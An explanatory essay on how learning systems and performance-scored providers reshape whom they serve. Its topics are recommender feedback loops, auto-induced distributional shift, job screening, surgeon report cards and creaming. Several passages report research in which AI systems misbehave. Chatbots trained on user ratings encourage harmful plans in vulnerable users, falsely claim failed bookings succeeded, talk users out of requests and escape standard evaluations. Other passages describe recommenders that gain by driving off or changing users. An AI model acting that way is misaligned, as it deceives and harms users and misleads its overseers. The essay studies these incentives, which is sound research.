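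The main difficulty is that value takes a long time to observe. *Mini-Game Lifetime Value Prediction in WeChat* (2025) forecasts what players will be worth over only 3, 7 and 30 days. Even 30 days would not have covered the three-month free period in the European television trial. *HT-GNN* (2026), on the advertising system of the Chinese search company Baidu, describes further problems. New users give a model little behavior to learn from, and most turn out to be worth almost nothing, while a few are worth a lot. Their value also changes when the platform alters its prices, incentives or number of ads, so a model trained last season may mispredict the value of this season's users.

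Many advertisers have too few sales to train even a purchase model. Meta recommends optimizing for purchases only if a campaign expects at least 50 a week, and 63% of the campaigns that Wernerfelt and colleagues recruited probably fell short. When the researchers included most of these smaller campaigns, the cost of switching to clicks fell from 31% to 24%. *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Alibaba, where many advertisers have so few results that a single day's cost per sale is unreliable. The platform therefore judges its bidding over seven-day windows. Customers who are still buying after six months are even rarer, so advertisers often have to use an early sign of value instead.

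A value target is also only as good as the number the advertiser supplies. *Dynamic Click Destinations* (2026), a paper about where to send people after they click on an ad, adds up the value of every resulting conversion, but that value may be reported, estimated by a model or replaced by a proxy. If a shop reports only the price of the first order, the system has no data on refunds, support costs or customers who leave when a discount ends. The effects of ads can also be delayed and build on one another. *Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (2025) proposes a bidding method that accounts for this, and notes that platforms typically optimize for engagement while advertisers care about long-term revenue.

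Even a perfect forecast of a customer's value doesn't show whether the ad made any difference. Suppose 80% of the loyal customers who bought after seeing the shop's ad would have bought anyway. The ad then adds only $20 of value per 1,000 views, so the shop loses at least $10 on them while its reports show a $70 profit. Wernerfelt and colleagues compared only clicks and purchases, so their results don't show how often this happens when advertisers bid for value. An advertiser could check for this loss by withholding the ad from a random tenth of the people the system selects and comparing their spending over the following year with that of the rest.

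## Learning systems that change who uses them

An advertising system decides who sees an offer, but software can also change who uses a service by working better for some people than for others. If a voice assistant often misunderstands people with a certain accent, many of them will stop using it, even though nobody meant to exclude them. The company then has fewer recordings of that accent to learn from, so the next version may understand it even worse.

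Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of change in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Distributional shift* is a change in the data a learning system receives, as when a system that learned to predict car crashes in summer is first used in snow. The shift is *auto-induced* when the system's own behavior causes it. Such a shift can change who the users are or what the same users want, much as an insurer's terms can cause adverse selection or moral hazard. It isn't always a problem, since a good collision warning changes its own future data by preventing collisions.

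### When poorly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled how a company that keeps retraining its software can lose a whole group of users. For each group,

users next round = users this round × share who stay + new users

The worse the model serves a group, the fewer of its members stay. The company then retrains the model to minimize the average error across its current users, so larger groups count for more.

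In one of their examples, a model has to give everyone the same number, but one group wants −1 and the other wants 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they wanted, and the share who stay is e^(−loss). If the groups are the same size, 0 minimizes the average loss, and 37% of each group stay. But if the first group makes up 60% of users, −0.2 minimizes the average loss. Then 53% of the first group stay and only 24% of the second, so the first group makes up an even larger share of users in the next round. The researchers show that the even split is unstable, so any small imbalance grows.

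A model can perform equally well for two groups at first and still end up performing poorly for one of them. In a simulated classification task, both groups began with 1,000 users and similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations eventually gave one group slightly more influence, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the other.

Hashimoto and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, retype tweets using an autocomplete system and say whether they would keep using it. Some tweets were in African-American English and others in standard American English. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate what would happen over many rounds. They also tested a training method that gives extra weight to whichever examples the model handles worst, without needing to know who belongs to which group. It raised the minority group's median satisfaction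 from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, but the other group did slightly worse. The method's weakness is that it also gives extra weight to mislabeled or malicious data, which even a good model would handle badly.

People who leave one service may find a better one. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyzes several services that retrain on their own users while groups of users move towards whichever service works best for them. Except in some finely balanced cases, each group ends up with a single service, and the average error across all users never rises. Competition thus removes some of the harm a single service can do. But the market can settle on an arrangement much worse than the best possible one, and in simulations where the number of services grew, some groups ended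 up worse off.

A service that has specialized in this way may also be unable to win anyone back. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, call this the "overspecialization trap". People avoid a service that serves them badly, so it never sees them and cannot learn to serve them better. In their model, each user sometimes goes to a habitual favorite and otherwise picks the service that predicts best for them. If habit decides at least half the time, each service ends up fitting only the people who already favor it. Its error on everyone else can be very large, even when a single model could have served the whole population well. An agent's score on its current users would not reveal this problem, because those are the people it serves well.

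As a remedy, Narang and colleagues propose that a service send sample cases to its rivals' models and learn from their answers. They tested this on census records from Alabama, with five simulated services predicting who had a job. The service that queried its rivals raised its accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, within a point or so of a model trained on everyone. About 50 queries gave most of the benefit. But the service needed a fairly good idea of which rival each kind of person preferred, and the users' preferences came from a clustering algorithm, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real customers.

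### A model whose accuracy rises by itself

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, study the same process with tools from evolutionary biology. Biologists call a species fitter if it leaves more offspring. Saig and Rosenfeld treat a group's accuracy as its fitness: groups that get better predictions than average make up a growing share of users, because satisfied people stay and invite their friends, and the other groups shrink. One standard rule for such growth, known as *replicator dynamics*, is

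new share = old share × group's accuracy ÷ average accuracy

Suppose a company's model is right 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another, the groups start out equal in size, and the company never changes the model.

| Rounds | First group's share | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.850 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.864 |
| 10 | 76% | 0.876 |
| 20 | 91% | 0.891 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.899 |

After ten rounds, average accuracy has risen by 2.6 points, although the model is exactly as accurate for each group as it was at the start. The whole rise is a composition effect, so a team with a bonus for average accuracy would earn it without improving the model. The company could detect this effect by separating the change in its mix of users from the change in accuracy within each group.

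Saig and Rosenfeld prove that whenever a company keeps one model and groups grow according to how accurate the model is for them, the group that the model serves best eventually makes up the entire user base. Average accuracy ends up at least as high as it began. Even a tiny initial advantage is enough for a group to displace the others, though this takes longer.

The shares alone don't show whether anyone left. If the company had 1,000 users at the start and 3,000 after ten rounds, the second group grew from 500 to about 700, just more slowly than the rest. If the total shrank to 800, the second group fell to under 200. The accuracy chart would look the same in both cases, but the company drove away most of the people it served worst only if the total shrank.

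New users can also keep one group from taking over. Suppose that, in Hashimoto and colleagues' equation, 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stay each round, and 100 new people join each group. The groups then settle at 1,000 and 500 users, with an average accuracy of about 0.867. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that no new users arrive, and they note that their results describe where a population is heading but not how fast. For most companies, a gradual shift toward one group is a more realistic worry than the other group's complete disappearance.

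### When retraining lets both groups stay

Retraining lets the company respond to the users it is losing, but it may not solve the problem. The company usually retrains to serve its current users, which leaves out the people who have already left.

Suppose a company can deploy either of two models. One is right 95% of the time for the first group and 75% for the second, and the other does the reverse. Each round, the company deploys whichever model is more accurate on its current users. If the first group starts with 51% of users, the company deploys the model that favors it. After ten rounds of replicator dynamics, the first group makes up 92% of users, and average accuracy has risen from 85% to 93%. If the second group had started with 51%, it would have grown to 92% instead.

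Saig and Rosenfeld prove more generally that if a company always retrains to the most accurate model available, every stable outcome has only one group left. This happens because, for any one model, average accuracy changes in a straight line as the mix of users changes. Retraining picks the highest line at each mix, so the company's average accuracy follows a curve that bends upward, like a bowl. If two groups get equal accuracy at some mix, that mix lies at the bottom of the bowl, where average accuracy is lowest, and any small change in the mix tends to grow.

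In practice, companies can't find the most accurate model, and the shortcuts they take may help groups coexist. A mix of two groups is stable if each group does better relative to the other as it becomes rarer. Saig and Rosenfeld found two ways ordinary training can produce this stability.

The first comes from the *proxy loss*, a smoother measure that most training methods minimize in place of the number of errors, which is hard to minimize directly. A proxy can bias a model against rare categories. If one group has few positive cases and the other has few negative ones, the two biases can cancel when both groups are present. When either group grows, it loses more from the other group's decline than it gains from its own growth.

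The second comes from memorizing mislabeled examples. A simple method called *nearest neighbor* gives each new case the label of the most similar case in its training data, so it repeats any labeling mistakes. If many cases of each group's most common type are mislabeled, each group is harmed most by its own data and benefits from the other group's presence.

When data is limited, accuracy can be higher with a mixed population, because each group's examples correct for gaps in the other's. But the mix was still unstable in Saig and Rosenfeld's example, and they suspect that limited data alone will rarely keep such a mix stable.

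The researchers tested these ideas on image-recognition systems, with sets of pictures standing in for groups of users. In one test, one group was ordinary photographs and the other was mirror images. A network reached 93.5% accuracy with an even mix and 92.6% when one group had taken over, but the even mix was unstable. So with real training methods, losing a group can lower accuracy as well as raise it. In the other test, the groups were handwritten digits, one mostly even and the other mostly odd, and the researchers mislabeled a fifth of each group's more common digits. The network largely memorized its training data, and the two groups settled into a stable mix with 80.4% accuracy, when the wrong labels limited accuracy to 84%.

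A company that knows the makeup of its users can also deliberately maintain a chosen mix. Saig and Rosenfeld show that it should train as if the imbalance ran the other way. If the target is an even split and the first group has reached 60%, the company trains as if that group had only 40%. In the example with two models, this would make the first group's share alternate between 51% and 45%. An agent rewarded for average accuracy would have no reason to train this way, because average accuracy would stay around 0.84 or 0.85 instead of rising to 0.93.

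### When a platform loses its creators

Many platforms also have to keep their suppliers. A video site needs creators as well as viewers, and its recommendations determine how many viewers each creator reaches. Suppose viewers rate sports videos at 10 and science videos at 8, but a bigger audience for science would attract enough good creators to raise its rating to 14. A recommender that always shows viewers what they like best today would keep showing sports, and the science creators would give up.

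*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) divides such a platform's loss into two parts. *Policy regret* is the loss from not making the best use of its current viewers and creators. *Population regret* is the loss from having a worse set of viewers and creators than the best policy would have built. The short-sighted recommender has no policy regret, since it always makes the best match available today, but it does not account for population regret at all.

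How much this matters depends on how creators respond. In a simulation with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of creators, the short-sighted recommender drove away so many creators that viewers ended up worse off than if it had picked videos at random. But it beat random recommendations in a second simulation, which used real viewing data from the KuaiRec dataset. Short-sighted recommendations are provably the best choice if every group of creators improves with growth at the same steady rate. They do the most harm when some groups have much more room to improve than others.

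Kiyohara and colleagues built a recommender that accounts for the future viewers and creators its choices would bring. It outperformed both alternatives in the first simulation. In the second, it roughly matched the short-sighted alternative, and a blend of the two did best. The recommender is designed to change its pool of viewers and creators, but its reward is viewers' total satisfaction, which depends partly on how many viewers there are. The same foresight could do harm if the reward were average accuracy, because the system could then increase its reward by losing people whose choices are hard to predict.

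### When a system gains from changing its users

In the examples so far, groups left as a side effect of ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues asked when a system would learn to cause such changes because they raise its reward. A recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can increase its reward by getting better at prediction or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, and its designers usually want only the first.

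"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would raise the reward. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does it. The incentive to drive people away is present in any recommender that predicts some types of user better than others. It may be hidden, meaning not revealed, if training optimizes only for the current click, because the benefit of losing a hard-to-predict user comes later. But a change in the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

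Krueger and colleagues built two simple "unit tests" to find out which training methods do this. In the first, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number is certain to be zero in the next round. The system can therefore make its future task easier by accepting a larger error now, and it fails the test if it does.

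The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A system that maximizes only its current reward should defect every time, which counts as passing. A system that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, as a recommender would if it sacrificed some accuracy today to get easier users tomorrow.

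Systems trained with ordinary methods passed both tests almost every time. The results changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a system side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes the copies' settings, such as how fast they learn. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the systems often failed.

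This can happen without any copy planning ahead. A copy that happens to cooperate for several rounds gets into a better position than one that keeps defecting, so it scores higher and leaves more duplicates. A company might create a similar effect by giving each of 20 versions of a recommender its own users for three months and keeping the most accurate version. That version could have won because it was better at predicting what users would do, or because more of its unpredictable users left.

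Systems can also fail without this kind of competition. The researchers tested *Q-learning*, a standard method in which a system keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. The system usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. This made its estimate for cooperation too high. From a starting point chosen to encourage this mistake, 10 of 30 runs ended up cooperating most of the time.

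### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives and a recommender chooses the top article. If the article interests the reader, that type of reader becomes more loyal and visits more often. Seeing an article also makes readers more interested in its subject. The recommender's task is to predict what each reader will click.

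Within a few hundred steps, almost all the site's readers typically belonged to a single type. The researchers had built a tendency to drift into the simulation, so this collapse doesn't show that a recommender steered the site toward it. The experiment tested whether population-based training would add to the drift, and it did. Accuracy improved faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster.

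Part of that extra drift might come from better recommendations, so the researchers also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training, while at low accuracy it caused less. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders could detect and exploit the incentive. If so, a company could test a weak version, find nothing wrong and then see the problem appear as the system improved. The 60% figure is specific to this simulation and is a poor guide to where a real system would start to have trouble. The overall pattern also depended on the site starting with a roughly even mix of readers, and on that mix changing faster than the readers' interests.

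The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, regularly moves each copy of a system into a different copy of its environment. A copy that invests in improving its environment then leaves the benefits to the next copy, so investing no longer helps it win. For the company with 20 recommenders, this would mean rotating user groups among the versions.

Context swapping brought both unit tests back to nearly normal results. The main exception was that very small populations with frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. But in the news simulation it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the readers changed. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the 20 copies of the site became different from one another, so a recommender that suited one set of readers didn't suit the next. A remedy that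 works in a very simple test may therefore fail where users' interests also change.

### Systems that anticipate who will apply

Later studies have examined stronger versions of these incentives, still with simulated behavior. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies software that screens job candidates and takes into account who will apply. Anyone who passes the screen takes a test that requires some effort, and the firm hires those who turn out to be qualified. Before applying, candidates can look up what share of the people in their group who pass the screen turn out to be qualified. If being hired is worth 1 and the effort of the test subtracts 0.7, applying makes sense only if that share is at least 70%.

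The firm wants the screen to be accurate only for people who apply, so it can raise its score by making the screen unreliable for groups that are hard to judge, which discourages them from applying. Horowitz and colleagues show that for common kinds of model, if fewer than 70% of the people in each group are qualified, the firm gets the highest accuracy when only one group applies.

The researchers tested this on a well-known set of census records, dividing people into four groups by race. With ordinary training, the screen was 85.2% accurate, and an average of three groups applied. When the training took account of who would apply, accuracy rose to 91.1%, but the average number of groups applying fell to 1.1. Because the researchers built this foresight into the training objective, the experiment shows how much a system could gain by influencing who applies, but not whether it would learn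 to do so on its own.

Requiring the screen to pass the same share of every group limits this power, because a firm then can't discourage one group while attracting another with a smaller share of qualified people. The rule controls the order in which groups drop out, but not how many do. In the census test, it reduced the average number of groups that applied to 0.6, so in some runs nobody applied.

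### Choosing users and choosing how to treat them

A system can also raise its reward by treating some of its users differently, without changing who they are. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users with temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Most of them gave good ratings for sound advice, but a small minority gave good ratings for encouragement to give in.

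Even when only 2% of users were easy to sway, the model learned to pick them out from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model could also target them without this hint. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language gave the same scores as before the training, because the model misbehaved only with a few people and the tests didn't resemble its conversations with them.

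An agent's total reward is Σ n_k r_k, where n_k is the number of people of type k and r_k is the reward the agent earns from each of them. The chatbot raised r_k for a certain type of user in an experiment that kept n_k fixed. The job-screening software mainly changed n_k by influencing who applied. The news recommender changed both, since it affected its readers' interests and how often each type visited. The right remedy depends on which term the system changes. If a company fixed the mix of users in its tests, it would remove the reward for driving people away, but the chatbot would still earn more by encouraging vulnerable users.

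In a second setting, a chatbot came closer to choosing whom to serve. It tried to book flights and other tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. Admitting the failure brought bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is a lot like creaming, because the chatbot discouraged requests that would have ended in bad ratings.

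Adding conversations that demonstrate safe behavior to the training data didn't solve the problem either. In the therapy setting, it helped little even when those conversations made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behavior in several fairly small language models, but they didn't test any of them on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

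Treating users differently could change the pool of users if it affects who comes back. Suppose that each month a chatbot keeps 95% of the users it flatters and 90% of everyone else. If the flattered users start as 2% of the total, they would make up about 7% of those remaining after two years. The chatbot would then get a growing share of its good ratings from the people it harms. This is an inference, because Williams and colleagues didn't model users leaving or returning.

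It is also uncertain whether a chatbot would learn to seek such delayed gains. Studies by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that recommenders can gain by influencing their users harmfully. Williams and colleagues also trained their own chatbots over conversations of up to ten steps, where a model could benefit from earlier influence. The training became unstable, and the models behaved no worse than those trained over one or two steps. The researchers think this is because their training method was weak, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improve.

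## Agents scored on the average result of those they serve

The booking chatbot improved its ratings by discouraging requests that would have gone badly. Surgeons and job-training centers can do much the same if they are judged on average results and can choose their cases.

The harm that creaming does depends on how much the people turned away would have gained. Suppose a surgeon refuses ten very ill patients, two of whom would die after an operation. The refusal causes four additional deaths if six of the ten would die without the operation, and none if only the same two would.

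### Published death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Supporters hoped these *report cards* would help patients find good surgeons and push the others to improve. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a surgeon who took hard cases wouldn't automatically look worse.

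Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, explain why surgeons might still avoid very ill patients. A surgeon who examines a patient learns things the state's records leave out, such as how severe the patient's diabetes is. Good and bad surgeons may also get similar results with healthy patients and differ mainly with sick ones, so a bad surgeon can hide a lack of skill by treating healthy patients. And because report cards are often based on few patients, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation. In one survey the researchers cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass candidates.

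To measure the effect on patients, Dranove and colleagues used the records of about 1.77 million heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on but not who has a heart attack, so this group includes the people they turned away. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They counted patients as sicker if they had been in the hospital during the year before the heart attack.

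| Within a year of the heart attack | Change for healthier patients (percentage points) | Change for sicker patients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.73 | −1.50 |
| Returned to the hospital with heart failure | −0.20 | +2.07 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| Died | +0.37 | +0.35 |

Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly less heart failure. Sicker patients had about as many bypasses as before, but fewer angioplasties, which open a blocked artery with a small balloon. They also returned to the hospital with heart failure more often, a large change given a base rate of 9.4%. The changes in deaths can't be distinguished from zero, although deaths among sicker patients rose by a clearer 0.8 points if the effects in both states are dated from 1993. Hospital spending on the average patient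 rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

The same report cards look like a success if one counts only the people who had surgery. Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found a similar improvement and credited better care. Dranove and colleagues attribute it to healthier people having the surgery. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the previous year. From 1990 to 1994, this spending fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed for those elsewhere. For heart attack patients, it rose by 8–9% both in the two states and elsewhere.

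Surgeons could have both avoided hard cases and become better at their work. A surgeon's patients can also be healthier on average without the surgeon having refused anyone. In the two states, bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier than before. This suggests that some very ill patients went to hospitals better equipped to treat them, which is what the report cards' supporters wanted.

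Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) notes that patients choose surgeons while surgeons also choose patients, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The post also argues that keeping the results private would reduce surgeons' incentive to select patients, but that report cards seem to improve quality only when they are public.

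Only two states published report cards, so some other local change in heart care could have affected the results. When the researchers compared these states with only three nearby ones, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in spending became too uncertain to confirm. The size of the harm is harder to explain, since heart failure rose by more than angioplasty fell. Dranove and colleagues suspect that hospitals became more cautious in other ways that the records don't show. Their data also cover at most the first four years of report cards, too few to show whether poor surgeons eventually improved or left.

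### Job training, where creaming cost less

Creaming seems to have done less damage in American job training. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 600 local centers offered low-income people classes, subsidized work and help with finding a job. The government scored each center on its trainees' wages and on how many had jobs when they left or 13 weeks later. A successful center could receive up to 20–30% more than its regular budget. The targets took some account of whom a center served, but a center could still raise its score by enrolling people who would soon have found work anyway.

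Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used an experiment at 16 centers to estimate how much total benefit is lost when centers choose people with better prospects. Accepted applicants were randomly assigned either to get access to the program or to wait at least 18 months. The researchers ranked each group by earnings and compared people at the same rank. Among women, the lowest fifth earned nothing with or without the program. From there up to the top tenth, the gain was roughly constant, so a center that chose women with better prospects within this range gave up little total benefit. This method assumes that training doesn't change people's rank order.

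The researchers also compared gains across groups with different schooling, work histories and use of welfare, and found few clear differences. They warn that they could have missed large differences in their samples. Women on welfare appeared to gain more than other women. If so, creaming would have left out some of the people training helped most.

If everyone gains about the same amount from training, creaming changes who gets help but not the program's total benefit. Heckman and colleagues therefore conclude that objections to creaming in this program have to rest on fairness. But the law directed centers to serve people who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" training. If the principal places more value on gains to needier people, creaming reduces the true value.

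The extent of creaming is also unclear. One study reviewed by Heckman and colleagues found that accepted applicants were less likely to enroll if they were Black, had little education or came from poorer families. Some may have chosen not to enroll. At the center in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favored applicants with *lower* expected earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest. The reward went to the center's budget and could not be paid to staff as bonuses, which may have made it easier to ignore.

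Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, are more critical of such systems, finding that most of the evidence shows that they encourage creaming and don't increase the average benefit of training. In a 2011 book chapter, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith again found little sign that creaming reduced the total benefit, and suggested that it might even have increased it slightly. Both conclusions can be right, since centers may have creamed without reducing the total benefit much.

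A more basic fault was that the scores barely measured what training achieved. Heckman and colleagues divided the experiment's participants into 43 overlapping groups and checked whether the groups that scored well soon after training were also the ones that gained most over 18 or 30 months. The relationship was weak and often negative. One likely reason is that successful training encourages some people to continue their education, which lowers their earnings at first and so could have cost the center money.

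### Three rewards for the same provider

Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, set out what a better score would need. In their model, a provider decides whom to treat, and a principal such as a health department chooses the reward. Let Y_i be patient i's outcome, and let T_i be 1 if the provider treats the patient and 0 if not. The principal also estimates u_i, the outcome the patient would have had without treatment, from the patient's recorded characteristics. The three rewards are

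average treated outcome: Σ Y_i T_i / Σ T_i

average treatment effect on the treated: Σ (Y_i − u_i) T_i / Σ T_i

total treatment effect: Σ (Y_i − u_i) T_i

Suppose there are three groups of 100 patients, and the provider can treat as many of them as it likes.

| Group | Survivors if treated | Survivors if untreated | Lives saved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 99 | 100 | −1 |
| Mild | 98 | 97 | 1 |
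| Severe | 70 | 30 | 40 |

A provider that maximizes its reward makes these choices:

| Reward | Whom the provider treats | Lives saved | Fewer than the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | Healthy | −1 | 42 |
| Average treatment effect on the treated | Severe | 40 | 1 |
| Total treatment effect | Mild and severe | 41 | 0 |

A provider scored on the average outcome of the patients it treats does best, at 99% survival, by treating only people who don't need treatment. The treatment kills one of them, and 70 severe patients die without it, 40 of whom it could have saved. Subtracting the outcome expected without treatment removes this incentive, because treating a healthy patient then lowers the score. But if the score is the average gain, the provider still has a reason to turn away mild patients, because their gain of 1 percentage point would lower the average from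 the 40 points gained by severe patients. If the score is the total gain instead, any patient who benefits raises it.

Wang and colleagues prove this more generally. They measure failure by *regret*, the gap between the best possible total benefit and the total benefit the provider's choices produce.

A provider scored on the average treated outcome treats only the type of patient with the best outcome after treatment. Regret can be arbitrarily large if untreated outcomes are unbounded. Survival rates are bounded, but as the example shows, the provider can still do more harm than good.

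A provider scored on the average treatment effect treats only the type that gains the most. It never does net harm, so its regret can't exceed the total available benefit, but that regret can still be large. If the mild group had 10,000 people instead of 100, treating them would save 100 lives, and the provider would still leave them out.

When the provider is scored on the total treatment effect, it treats everyone who would benefit, and regret is zero. Regret is still zero when the provider faces limits on whom it can treat, as long as the estimates of untreated outcomes are right on average.

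Replacing the average with a total would not be enough without also subtracting the untreated outcome. A provider rewarded for the number of treated patients who survive would treat all 300 people. That would save 40 lives on balance, but it would put 100 healthy people through a treatment that kills one of them.

Totals are also a poor way to rank hospitals, because a hospital with twice as many patients in each group would save 82 lives and rank above an equally skilled one that saved 41. Wang and colleagues suggest weighting each hospital's results as if all hospitals had the same mix and number of patients. Positive weights don't change whom a hospital wants to treat, since a patient who benefits still adds to its score.

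The model simplifies the New York case, which Wang and colleagues use as an example of rewarding the average outcome among treated patients. New York's adjusted rates accounted for how sick patients were. But they covered only people who had surgery, so a surgeon faced no penalty if someone they refused then died.

### When the provider knows more than the principal

The total treatment effect works perfectly only if the principal knows as much about each patient as the provider does. For example, the severe patients might all look the same in the records, but a doctor can see that 20 of them are frail.

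| Severe patients | Number | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Real gain per patient | Gain the principal credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 20 | 26% | 6% | 20 points | −4 points |
| Others | 80 | 81% | 36% | 45 points | 51 points |

The principal estimates that 30% of severe patients survive untreated. This is correct for the group as a whole but too high for the frail patients in it, so treating them lowers the provider's score even though it would save four of them. The provider can therefore still raise its score by creaming within a group that the principal believes it has accounted for. If it turns the frail patients away, its score rises from 41 to 41.8, while the number of lives saved falls from 41 to 37.

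Wang and colleagues show that the damage depends on how much the provider's extra information matters. Let γ be the average gap between the untreated outcome that the principal estimates and the one that the provider knows. Regret per patient is then at most 2γ, and in some cases it comes close to γ. In the example, the gaps add up to 9.6 lives across all the patients, so at most about 19 lives could be lost because of the provider's private knowledge, and four actually are.

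Where the principal gets its estimates also matters. If it estimated untreated survival from the patients this provider turned away, it would see only the frail ones and conclude that just 6% of severe patients survive untreated. The provider's refusals would thus lower the baseline it is judged against, and the principal would credit it with a gain of 75 points for each of the other 80 patients, instead of 45.

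Patients can be harmed more when the principal knows a little more about them. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on 7,264 people from a trial of stroke drugs and treated its estimates as the truth. Under these estimates, adding heparin to aspirin helped 1,360 patients and harmed the other 5,904. A principal that knew everything in the records could use the total treatment effect to get exactly the right people treated. If the principal knew nothing about individual patients, the provider's choices left patients worse off overall than if nobody had received heparin. If it knew only each patient's age and sex, the harm was about 30% greater than if it knew nothing.

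In a second test, on horses with colic, a principal that knew nothing about individual animals still got about two-thirds of the possible benefit from surgery. In the stroke test, mistakes about whom to treat were more likely to do harm because most patients were better off without heparin. Knowing fewer than half of the 20 recorded patient characteristics was enough to reduce the principal's regret considerably, when those characteristics were chosen for how much they revealed about untreated outcomes. Both tests compute how a perfectly calculating provider would respond, so they don't show what real doctors would do.

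### From refusing patients to delaying them

A principal might try to stop creaming by penalizing refusals, but a provider can also avoid patients by making them wait. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explores this with Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital released in May. Its care teams follow formulas that weigh money, patients' health, bonuses and fatigue. They can accept, refuse or delay patients, choose how much effort to put in, and exaggerate how ill someone is to collect a higher payment.

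| What the teams care about | Complex patients refused | Simple patients refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither money nor health | 54.2% | 30.1% |
| Mostly money | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| Money and health equally | 15.7% | 0.2% |
| Mostly health | 2.6% | 7.8% |

Teams with little interest in money or health refused many patients because each one meant more work. Once the teams cared about money, they refused far fewer, because each refusal lost them a payment. But they began to delay the expensive patients. When they cared equally about money and health, they delayed 29% of complex patients and only 1% of simple ones. A hospital that tracked only refusals would have seen a large improvement but missed these delays, which were much of the remaining problem.

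The teams' bonuses depended on a score that rewarded health and subtracted points for waiting times, refusals and costs. But in the setting with equal weights, teams with higher scores tended to achieve worse health, with a correlation of −0.66. Larger bonuses made the correlation more negative. Auditing the teams' bills reduced exaggerated diagnoses but more than doubled the teams' preference for simple patients.

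Heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania also waited longer after the report cards appeared. The share who had a catheter examination of the heart within a day of admission fell by roughly three to four percentage points. Dranove and colleagues think the delays occurred because hospitals needed time to select and sort patients. But the delays affected both healthier and sicker patients, so they don't closely match the pattern in the simulation.

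The simulation shows how one form of avoidance can replace another, but not how often this happens in real hospitals. The researchers wrote the formulas for the teams' behavior and did not calibrate them to a particular hospital. They checked only that the simulated teams responded in the directions earlier health research would predict.

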